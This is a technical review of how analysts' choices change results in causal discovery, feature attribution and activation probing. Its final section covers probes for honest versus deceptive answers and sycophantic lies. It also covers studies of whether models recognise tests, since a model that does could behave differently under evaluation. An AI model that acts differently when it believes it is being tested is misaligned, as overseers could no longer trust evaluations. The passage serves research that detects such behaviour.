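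With four equal groups, the remaining correlation is about 0.04 and the statistic about 1.4, so PC will usually leave the connection out. With 10,000 rows, the statistic rises to about 4.4 and the false connection returns. Finer groups reduce the problem but leave fewer rows for each combination of categories, which weakens the chi-squared and G² tests. Merging categories has the same effect as coarse binning. If an analyst combines former and current smokers, the difference between them can still link the causes of smoking to its consequences.

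An analyst can defend a choice of how many groups to use, and should vary it, but the numbers that stand for unordered categories are arbitrary. Suppose three equally large regions have the codes 1, 2 and 3, and everyone in them earns 10, 20 and 10 respectively. The correlation between code and income is 0. Swapping the codes of the second and third regions raises it to 0.87. An algorithm that treats the codes as quantities will find a connection under one numbering and miss it under the other, so the analyst needs a test designed for categories.

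### Names in a prompt to a language model

PC and hill-climbing use a variable's name at most to sort the columns, whereas a language model processes the name as text. The model can answer whether altitude affects temperature or the reverse without seeing any data, because its training text contains a lot about temperature on mountains. Changing a name removes information that the model may use, so the relabelling condition from the first section doesn't apply to it in the usual way.

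To find out where such a graph comes from, the analyst can give the model the same data summary in several versions:

| Version of the prompt | What the model can use |
|---|---|
| Original names | names and data |
| Neutral names, such as V1 and V2 | data only |
| Names shuffled between the columns | data and names that contradict each other |
| Original names, columns in another order | the same as the first version |

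If the true graph has 15 arrows and the model draws 12 of them with the original names but only 4 with neutral ones, most of its success came from the names. With shuffled names, the analyst should compare the model's answer with both the graph that fits the data and the graph that fits the misplaced names. The fourth version, which reorders the columns, tests for a fault, because column order normally carries no information about causes. Language models can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so the analyst needs to repeat an unchanged prompt for comparison. If arrows change in 10% of repeats and in 30% of reordered prompts, column order has an effect beyond the variation between runs.

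Analysts can legitimately use variable names when they want the best graph for a practical purpose and treat the model's answer as background knowledge. Age can cause an illness but not the reverse, and ignoring this would throw away good information. The analyst should then report which arrows came from the names, and shouldn't cite the medical literature as independent confirmation of those arrows, because the model probably learned them from the same literature.

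When researchers use a published network to measure how well a model discovers causes, the model may reproduce the answer from its training data. The Asia network and the protein network, for example, appear in many papers and software manuals. Replacing "tub" and "lung" with descriptions such as "has tuberculosis" keeps the medical meaning but makes the published text harder to match. A large drop in accuracy after that change suggests that the model had memorised the benchmark. If accuracy stays high, the model could be using general medical knowledge, but it may also have matched the new wording to the published network. A network published after the model's training ended is a better test.

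### Relabelled graphs and random controls

Shuffling variable names can also help an analyst check a graph against the data, whether the graph came from a language model or elsewhere. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig et al., 2023) proposes counting the independencies that the graph implies but the data contradict. The analyst then moves the variable names to other positions in the same graph, counts again, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of relabelled graphs that fit at least as well as the original. All of them have the same shape and number of arrows, so a sparse graph is compared only with equally sparse ones.

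Small graphs can't get a very low p-value on this test. A chain of three variables can be labelled in six ways, but the chain and its reverse imply the same independencies, so even a chain that fits the data perfectly has a p-value of at least 2/6 = 0.33. The minimum is 2/24 = 0.08 with four variables and 2/120 = 0.017 with five. A graph that connects every pair of variables implies no independencies, so all its relabelled copies fit equally well.

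A low p-value shows only that the names are in better positions than random ones. Most relabelled copies of a ten-variable graph are badly wrong, so a graph with several false arrows may still do better than nearly all of them.

When the true graph is known, as in a benchmark, random graphs provide a similar control. Suppose a graph with ten variables has 15 connections among its 45 possible pairs. A random skeleton of 15 connections contains five of the true ones on average, and about one in twenty such skeletons contains eight or more. An algorithm that proposes 15 connections and finds eight of the true ones has therefore only just done better than chance.

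In practice the margin can be small, as it is on the protein data. Reisach and colleagues (2023) compared several algorithms with a control that puts the variables in a random order and regresses each one on those before it. They used the structural Hamming distance and the structural intervention distance, and lower is better for both. The second counts the pairs of variables for which the learned graph would lead to a wrong estimate of an intervention's effect.

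| Method | Structural intervention distance | Structural Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 43.7 | 11.4 |
| Sorting by variance | 45.1 | 15.5 |
| Sorting by R² | 48.1 | 14.4 |
| FGES | 48.4 | 12.8 |
| Random order | 52.6 | 16.2 |
| Empty graph | 53 | 17 |

These figures are averages over 30 resampled data sets. PC was clearly better than the random order on both measures, but its graphs still had about 11 errors for a network with 17 connections. FGES ranked second by Hamming distance and fourth by intervention distance, so the ranking of the algorithms depends on the analyst's choice of measure.

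## Attributing a network's output to its input features

Unlike a causal graph, which describes the process behind the data, an input attribution describes a trained network. The analyst can run that network on any input, but the scores still depend on the analyst's choices, because attribution methods calculate different quantities and each has several settings to choose. Some methods also start from a causal graph, so their scores can change with the column order or units of the data used to learn it.

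### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes with feature i. For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), both gradients are 1. They add up to 2 although the output is 1, so they don't divide the output between the features.

Integrated gradients do divide it. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline b to the input x and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

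IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα.

Integrated gradients scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. With the baseline b = (0, 0), the line to x passes through the points (α, α), where ∂f/∂x₁ = α. Integrating from α = 0 to 1 gives x₁ a score of ½, and by symmetry x₂ gets the same. With the baseline (0, 1), only x₁ changes along the line, so x₁ gets all of f(x) − f(b).

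| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the loan example, changing the baseline also changed the sum of the scores. Here all three baselines give an output of 0 and the scores always add up to 1, so every row explains why the output is 1 rather than 0. The analyst therefore has to report the baseline itself as well as its output.

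Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among the members of a team. The analyst defines a value function v(S), the output when only the features in the set S are known. A feature's score is its average contribution over every order in which the n features could become known:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over the sets that don't contain i. For f = x₁x₂, suppose unknown features take the value 0. If x₁ comes first, it adds nothing because x₂ is still 0, and x₂ then adds 1. The other order reverses this, so the average is (½, ½).

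This matches integrated gradients from (0, 0), but the two methods can give different results. For f = x₁x₂² with the same input and baseline, integrated gradients are (⅓, ⅔), while Shapley values are still (½, ½). Integrated gradients depend on how the output changes between the baseline and the input, whereas Shapley values depend only on the outputs at the four corners, where x₁x₂ and x₁x₂² are equal.

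Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe three common value functions in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A single-reference value function sets unknown features to a fixed baseline. An interventional one fills them in from background data regardless of the known features, and averages the outputs. A conditional one averages only over cases that match the known features. If a person's height is 1.95 metres, the interventional version may run the network on that height with a weight of 45 kilograms, a combination that is very rare. The conditional version avoids this, but the analyst must first estimate how weight depends on height. The interventional and conditional versions give the same scores when the features are independent, but generally differ otherwise.

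### Background data, groups, classes and sampling

An analyst who uses several background rows can average the attributions or average the rows. Suppose f = x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1), and the background rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Averaging the two sets of integrated gradients gives ½ for each feature. Using the average row (½, ½) as a single baseline gives ⅜ for each, because the output at that baseline is ¼ and the attributions sum to the remaining ¾. If the features are yes-or-no answers, no real case matches the average row.

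A constant baseline can also give low scores to important regions that match it, according to *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which deals with flood detection in satellite radar images. Calm water looks dark on radar, so a black baseline could give the flood itself a low score.

Grouping features can change the scores of features outside the group. For f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature has a Shapley value of ⅓. If the analyst treats x₁ and x₂ as one feature, that group and x₃ get ½ each, so x₃'s score rises from ⅓ to ½. With integrated gradients, the group's score is the sum of its members' scores, ⅔, and x₃ stays at ⅓. The difference matters when an analyst has to choose between pixels and regions, or between single words and phrases.

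When a network has several outputs, the analyst also chooses which one to explain. Suppose an image classifier scores "cat" as 2 × fur + 1 × whiskers and "dog" as 2 × fur. If both features equal 1 and the baseline is zero, fur contributes 2 to the cat score and whiskers contribute 1. But fur contributes nothing to the difference between the cat and dog scores, which depends on whiskers alone. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore requires all methods in a comparison to explain the same single number. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

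Computing exact Shapley values requires the output for every set of features, or about a million sets for 20 features, so most software samples feature orders at random. In the x₁x₂ example, each sampled order gives either (1, 0) or (0, 1). With ten independent orders, the standard error of each score is 0.16, and one feature ranks above the other in about three runs out of four, although their exact Shapley values are equal. Pairing each order with its reverse removes the error in this example. In general, an analyst can repeat the calculation with new random seeds to see how much the scores vary.

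Integrated gradients have no sampling error with a fixed baseline, but software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. With ten steps and the gradient measured at the end of each, both features score 0.55. The analyst can detect the error by comparing their total, 1.1, with f(x) − f(b).

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets and eight predictive models, using top-k agreement and five other measures. The methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data.

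In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict. The 84% figure is a weaker indication of the size of the problem, because it includes people who had seen any form of disagreement, and most interviewees counted a different order among the top features as disagreement.

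Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reply that the methods mainly differ in what they measure and not in how well they measure it. They trained a network on simulated data from the formula

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise.

X₁ has a mean of 0 and X₂ a mean of 2. X₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, and X₄ is 1 in 40% of cases and otherwise 0. The table shows the results of applying several methods to the formula itself, without the noise, for a case with X₁ = 1, X₂ = 2.5, X₃ = 1 and X₄ = 1.

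| Method | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | X₃ |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | X₂ |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | X₂ |
| Integrated gradients, average baseline | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | X₁ |
| Interventional Shapley values | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | X₁ |

Three different features rank first depending on the score, although the formula has no interactions and every score is correct by its own definition. X₃ has a Shapley value of 0 because X₃² in this case equals its population average of 1.

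Even the sign of a score can depend on the baseline. If X₂ is 1.5, it scores 1.5 against a baseline of zero and −0.5 against a baseline of the average. One data scientist whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed gave an example with loan denials, in which one method counted a bankruptcy toward the denial and another counted it against. The methods may only have used different baselines, so the opposite signs don't necessarily mean that either method made an error.

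Koenen and Wright also reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending. Except for plain gradients, the methods gave any one feature scores that were highly correlated across people, but their rankings of the features for each person differed. This can happen in the simulated example too, where the two baselines always give X₂ scores exactly 2 apart. The scores correlate perfectly across cases, but the difference of 2 can change X₂'s rank.

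The reply explains much of the disagreement, but practitioners must still decide which quantity they need. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes the question people use a method to answer from the quantity the method estimates. For input attributions, that quantity is either the output's local sensitivity to a feature or the feature's contribution relative to a baseline the analyst chose. For example, a loan applicant needs the sensitivities to learn which small change would raise the rating most, but needs the contributions relative to a typical applicant to learn why that applicant did better.

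Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices such as the value function and the baseline, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. With that information, an analyst can match two methods before comparing their scores. Both should explain the same output in terms of the same features, with the same value function and baseline, and the approximation error should be small. In the table, integrated gradients averaged over the background data would equal the Shapley values exactly. After matching, scores can still differ because the methods use different rules for sharing an interaction, as with (⅓, ⅔) and (½, ½) for x₁x₂², and no further data could show which rule is right.

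*GRANITE* (2026) instead looks for regions of the data in which the methods agree. In its example, which includes the term 3X₁X₂, raising X₁ raises the output if X₂ is positive and lowers it if X₂ is negative. These opposite effects cancel in one kind of attribution but remain visible in another. An analyst who splits the cases by the sign of X₂ gets a clear effect of X₁ in each group.

Analysts often try to pick the best attribution method with a deletion test, in which they replace the highest-scoring features with baseline values and measure how far the output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods on such tests depends heavily on the baseline. In the x₁x₂ example, suppose an attribution ranks x₁ first. Deleting x₁ with the baseline (0, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the attribution passes. With the baseline (1, 0), deletion replaces x₁ = 1 with 1,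 so the output doesn't change and the same attribution fails. The test therefore mostly favors attributions computed with the same baseline that the test uses.

Training can also make the methods agree more closely. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) penalised a network during training when its gradients and integrated gradients differed. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between two methods that the penalty didn't include also rose, from 56% to 79%. On another data set, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

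Schwarzschild and colleagues expected the penalty to make the network more nearly linear, which would explain the gains. But the loan rating in the first section is perfectly linear, and its top feature still depends on the baseline. A network trained with the penalty may be easier to explain, but its owner still has to choose a baseline to compare each case with.

### Attributions that use a causal graph

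Suppose a network returns f = x₂, where X₂ is a copy of X₁ and both have mean 0. For an input where both equal 1, the analyst wants to explain why the output is 1 rather than its average of 0.

With interventional Shapley values, fixing X₁ doesn't change the output, because the calculation fills in X₂ from the background data, so X₁ scores 0 and X₂ scores 1. With conditional values, knowing either variable reveals the other, so whichever comes first in the order gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each variable ½. Neither method needs a causal graph.

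Asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional value function but use only orders in which causes come before their effects. If the analyst assumes that X₁ causes X₂, X₁ must come first and the scores are (1, 0), while assuming the opposite direction gives (0, 1). Causal Shapley values use all orders, but their value function describes what would happen if someone set the known variables by intervention, so setting X₂ changes X₁ only if X₂ causes X₁.

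| Method | Scores if X₁ → X₂ | Scores if X₂ → X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Conditional Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Causal Shapley values | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |

The interventional scores correctly describe the network, which reads only X₂. The asymmetric scores also reflect how the inputs arise outside the network, where X₁ may be the source of all the information in X₂. A developer looking for a bug needs the interventional scores. To find out whether a network that never sees an applicant's sex still responds to it through occupation, an analyst needs a method that traces causal effects between variables.

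The choice between the last two columns is harder to defend when the graph is learned from data. X₁ → X₂ and X₂ → X₁ are Markov equivalent, so the learned direction may depend on the order of the features in the data or on their units. If X₂ contains a little noise, a graph learned by hill-climbing in bnlearn would give nearly all the asymmetric credit to whichever feature comes first in the data. With a graph learned by least squares, changing the units could move the credit from one feature to the other.

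An analyst who has only a CPDAG should calculate the attribution for every graph it represents and report the range. Here the asymmetric score of X₁ would range from 0 to 1, which shows that the data don't determine the score.

### Causal integrated gradients on gene data

Shapley methods that use a causal graph are too slow for thousands of features. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, build the graph into integrated gradients instead. They fit a model that predicts each feature from its direct causes. As the calculation moves from the baseline to the input, the part of a feature's movement that its causes predict counts towards those causes, and only the rest counts towards the feature itself:

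Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂α) dα + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xⱼ)(∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα.

The first term is the direct effect of feature i, where ∂xᵢ/∂α is the part of the feature's movement that its causes don't predict. The sum runs over the features j that i directly affects. Suppose the fitted model is X₂ = 0.6 × X₁ and f = x₂. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), X₁ predicts 0.6 of the movement in X₂, so the scores are 0.6 for X₁ and 0.4 for X₂. If X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, the scores are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, the same as the asymmetric Shapley values.

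Michiels and colleagues trained a network on the activity of 6,941 genes to recognise blood cells exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers defences against viruses. The true causal graph is unknown, so they used one from OmniPath, a database of published molecular interactions. They dropped the quarter of the connections with the weakest evidence and removed 399 more to eliminate loops. This left 11,737 connections among 3,792 genes. The remaining 3,149 genes have no connections, so for them the method reduces to ordinary integrated gradients.

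The researchers judged the scores partly against a second gene graph, which the program SCENIC estimates from the activity data and known binding patterns. SCENIC's results depend on its random seed. Across ten runs on the same data, the connections from any two runs had a Jaccard index of only 0.58 to 0.60, so they kept those that appeared in at least eight runs. Because SCENIC's graph wasn't used to calculate the attributions, the experiment tested only one prior graph on real data and doesn't show how the scores would change under another.

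Causal integrated gradients ranked the genes at the top of both graphs higher than ordinary integrated gradients did. For the OmniPath graph, this is partly a product of the method itself, which moves credit towards causes in that graph. The result on the SCENIC graph is better evidence, though SCENIC also relies on curated knowledge about which genes regulate others.

The two methods also produced very different lists. Depending on the cell type, 94% to 100% of the first ten genes from ordinary integrated gradients had clearly changed their activity after exposure, compared with 34% to 52% for the causal version. Michiels and colleagues explain that the causal version favours the regulators behind the response, whose own activity often changes little. A biologist would want the ordinary list to find a marker of exposure and the causal list to find a cause to investigate.

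The researchers introduced errors into a known graph in simulated data to see how they affect the attribution scores. The task was to rank the genes that drive a cell's development above all the others. The ranking from the correct graph scored 97.8, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect.

| Share of connections among the driving genes changed | Removed | Reversed | False ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
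| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

False connections did little harm, probably because they had no predictive value in the fitted model. Reversed arrows did the most harm, and arrow directions were also the least stable part of the learned graphs in the yeast study. The results in the table are therefore much more encouraging for graphs that experts compile from experiments than for graphs learned from observational data alone.

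### Attributions across retrained networks

The copied variable also shows why attributions can change when an analyst retrains a network. Networks that compute x₁, x₂ or (x₁ + x₂)/2 make identical predictions whenever X₂ equals X₁, so the random starting weights may determine which one training produces. Their interventional Shapley values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) respectively, and each correctly describes its own network.

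Conditional Shapley values are (½, ½) for all three networks, and causal integrated gradients are (1, 0) for all three if the graph contains X₁ → X₂. The relations between the features determine both sets of scores here, so the scores are stable but don't show which feature a network uses. Michiels and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained their gene network with five seeds. For genes at the top of the SCENIC graph, the typical standard deviation of a gene's rank, as a fraction of the list's length, was 0.11 with the causal version, 0.13 with integrated gradients and 0.19 with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values. Unrelated rankings would give 0.28. Even at 0.11, a gene typically moved by more than 700 places.

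*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) studied networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers by choosing one stop at a time. Afifi combined three network designs with two ways of handling constraints such as vehicle capacity, trained four copies of each of the six versions with different seeds, and compared the copies' gradient attributions. Two copies agreed on the most important customer in only 50% to 52% of comparisons, but on the most important family of features, such as demand or time windows, in 63% to 99%.

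Afifi gives no chance level for either result. If two copies each picked a customer at random from all 50, they would agree 2% of the time. The reported 50% is far higher, although chance agreement rises towards the end of a route, when fewer customers remain. With four families, random picks would agree 25% of the time. But if every copy names the same family in 97% of its decisions, two copies will agree about 94% of the time even if their exceptions are unrelated. The 99% agreement may therefore mean only that one family nearly always comes first.

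That family also changed with the attribution method. For one of the three designs, gradients gave about 60% of the total score to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients gave the largest share, over 40%, to time windows. A claim such as "capacity drives this network's decisions" could therefore be almost perfectly stable under retraining but fail when the analyst switched methods. Afifi's deletion test didn't help to choose between the methods, because deleting the top-ranked customer changed the decision about equally often under each.

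Agreement falls further when the analyst switches to a different kind of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared attributions for models built from decision trees with those for linear models. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and a linear one. Although neither kind of model is a neural network, the result shows that accurate predictions don't determine the attribution.

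Whether unstable attributions are a problem depends on the claim they are used to support. A bank explaining a decision made by the network it uses can ignore what a retrained copy would have done. A biologist who uses a network to find genes worth studying is making a claim about cells, and a gene's high rank in only one of five trained networks is weak evidence for that claim.

### Randomisation checks

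An explanation of a network should change if the network does. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the weight test, the analyst replaces the trained weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output down, and compares the heat maps before and after. In the label test, the analyst trains the same network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its heat maps with those of the network trained on the true labels. The network trained on shuffled labels has learned no real relation between images and classes, so if the heat maps look the same, they can't be showing such a relation.

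Plain gradients passed these tests, but guided backpropagation maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Multiplying the gradient by the input can also produce a map that resembles the input whatever the network's weights. In an image of a white digit on a black background, every black pixel has the value 0 and so scores 0, which means that even a network with random weights produces a map in the shape of the digit.

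Later work questioned how much the tests prove. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results may come from the choice of tasks. If each image contains only the object, correct maps for a trained network and a random one could both trace the object's outline. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that randomising a network from the top down leaves much of the lower layers' influence in place, since units with large activations probably still contribute strongly to the output. A good method's maps should therefore change only partly. They also found that meaningless noise maps do well on the test, so analysts shouldn't rank methods by how much their maps change.

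Despite these criticisms, the tests are still useful as a minimum check. If randomising every layer does not change a map, the analyst needs to explain why before using it. A change shows only that the map depends on the weights.

Researchers still use the tests, sometimes in altered form. Afifi deleted the top-scoring customer in trained and randomised networks and compared how often the decision changed. For one attention-based design, it changed 47% of the time in trained networks and 27% in randomised ones, a ratio of 1.7. The ratios for the other two designs were 3.5 and 4.2. Afifi concludes that part of the first design's attribution comes from its architecture rather than from training.

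Afifi also reports that deleting the customer lowered the log-probability of the chosen stop by 6.18 in the trained attention network but by only 0.01 in the random one. The random network may instead have given the stops almost equal probabilities, so that a tiny change was enough to alter its choice. In that case, its flip rate would be weak evidence about the attribution. Comparing the two networks' attribution scores directly, as Adebayo and colleagues did with heat maps, would avoid this problem.

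Randomisation can't help an analyst choose a baseline. The attributions (½, ½), (1, 0) and (0, 1) for f = x₁x₂ all depend on the function, so all three would normally change if someone replaced it with a random one.

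## Choosing a probe for a network's internal activations

A probe supports a more general claim than an attribution, which explains only one output. The claim might be that a network's activations distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. To build a probe, an analyst chooses which property to detect, how to label examples of it, which prompts to use, and which layer and tokens to read. The analyst also chooses the type of classifier, how tightly to constrain it, and which examples to test it on. Any of these choices can change the probe's score, and some can change which of two networks scores higher.

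### The property and its labels

A probe's training labels can fit more than one property. Suppose an analyst wants to detect the correct answer to a question, but collects activations only from prompts that the model answers correctly. The correct answer and the model's answer are then the same in every example, so the probe may detect either, and more examples of this kind can't show which.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares two probes on one prompt variant, one refitted for that variant and one carried over unchanged. Both scored perfectly on held-out examples of the kind used for training. On a further set of trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986. An analyst who had only the refitted probe might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

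In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A claim about a "truth probe" should therefore name the kinds of statement that the probe's labels cover.

### Contrast prompts

Many recent probes use a difference of means. The analyst collects activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, subtracts one average from the other, and uses the result as a direction. A new activation's score is its dot product with that direction. Researchers have used this method to study whether larger models distinguish tests from real use more clearly, because a model that recognises a test could behave differently during it. One set of prompts must indicate a test and the other ordinary use, but the method has no rule for wording them.

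Noël wrote six prompts of each kind and wrapped them around identical task text, which gives 36 pairs. The study then scored each pair's direction on 400 public items labelled as testing or deployment, using

max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen testing item scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment item, so guessing gives 0.5. Three of the pairs gave these scores for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters:

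| Deployment prompt | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production system serving an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

All three pairs use the same evaluation prompt, which tells the model that human supervisors are watching. An analyst who used the first pair would report that awareness of testing grows with model size, while one who used the third would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

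A correlation across four models could easily be noise. To check, Noël repeatedly split the scoring items in half and calculated each pair's slope on both halves. The slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller sets, so the choice of items doesn't explain the differences between pairs. But both halves used the same four models, so this doesn't show that a pair would have the same slope on other models. In two more model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, some correlations were also positive and others negative, although 67% and 83%, respectively, were positive.

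In a generalizability analysis of the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. The reliability of a ranking based on one prompt pair was 0.018, far below the conventional threshold of 0.8. Unlimited scoring items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. Adding prompts helps more because the order of the models changes with the prompt, and the interaction between models and prompts was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between models and items. About nine prompt pairs would be enough to reach 0.8 if the models differed as much as published scores imply, but no number of pairs would be enough with the differences measured here.

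The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from four small models in one family. The models' share of the variance was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, with reliabilities of 0.067 and 0.263. A single author designed all the prompts, and a more uniform set would have produced less variation. Noël replies that the correlations in two published studies, by Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and by Manek (2026), fall within the range of the 36 pairs. Results from all three model families support the more modest conclusion that one prompt pair can't establish a ranking of models. The study leaves open whether models represent being tested at all.

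### Layers, tokens and unstated settings

Analysts often probe every layer and report the best one. The location of the best layer can be much less stable than its score. Manek reported that the layer where evaluation awareness peaks shifts with model size. When Noël resampled the items, the peak moved across 26% of a model's layers in the median case and up to 83%. The highest-scoring layers have almost equal scores, so a small change in the data can move the peak a long way. The depth may really shift with model size, but the position of the highest score can't show that. Reporting how often each layer scores highest across resamples would show how unstable the peak is.

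The analyst also decides which tokens to read. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared training on the last token, on the average over tokens, and on every token separately. It used the average, with layer 33 and logistic regression, because these choices worked well across data sets. This is a sensible way to choose, as long as the final score comes from data that wasn't used to make the choice.

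In Noël's study, two directions from the same prompt pair but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Directions from different pairs had a mean cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Averaging over tokens could exaggerate the effect of a long contrast prompt, but it doesn't explain this disagreement, because the mean cosine between pairs was still 0.35 when only the last token was used.

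Published descriptions also leave out smaller settings, such as which layers to search, whether to drop blank tokens, whether to shorten long prompts, and how the file marks line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit one published description. Differences between these versions accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the analysis that included them, more than any other source. Once during the project, changing only the line endings reversed the sign of a main result. Line endings are as arbitrary as column order, and an analyst can remove this source of disagreement by publishing the code and the exact prompt files.

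### Trained probes and differences of means

A trained linear probe also defines a direction, but training chooses the weights that best separate the labelled examples. Suppose two units each have a variance of 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.8. The first unit's average is 1 higher in honest answers than in deceptive ones, and the second unit's average is the same in both. For normally distributed activations, the best linear weights are

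w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ the covariance matrix within each class. An analyst who penalises large weights can use (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ instead, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix.

| Direction | Weights, rescaled | AUROC | Cosine with the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 |
| Trained, penalty λ = 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
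| Trained, no penalty | (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The trained probe subtracts the second unit's activation because the two units share much of their noise. This improves classification, but the negative weight doesn't mean that honesty lowers the second unit's activation. A stronger penalty turns the trained direction towards the difference of means, so reporting the use of logistic regression doesn't specify a direction unless the analyst also reports the penalty.

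The distinction matters for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Adding the difference of means moves an average deceptive example to the honest average, while adding the unpenalised weights also lowers the second unit, a change unrelated to honesty. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) therefore measures separately how well each direction predicts a property and how well it steers.

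In real models the two directions can be close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them in two models and found average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion. For honesty, the averages were 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

### Control tasks and stronger probes

A flexible probe may learn a task by itself and reveal little about the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check that researchers still use. In the control task, the analyst gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so a probe can do well only by memorising which label goes with each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

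They tested the idea on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't consistently improve selectivity, and using fewer hidden units worked better. The preferred layer depends on the measure, because linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on its second (31.4 against 26.0).

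Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that analysts should use the strongest probe they can find. If the aim is to measure how much information activations R contain about a property T, then every probe q gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T before seeing the activations R, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss when predicting T from R. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter lower bound on the information, so deliberately weakening the probe leads to an underestimate.

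By the same reasoning, a network's activations can't contain more information about a property than the sentence they are computed from, which is a problem for probing in general. Pimentel and colleagues therefore compared BERT with a control that kept only each word's identity. The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages.

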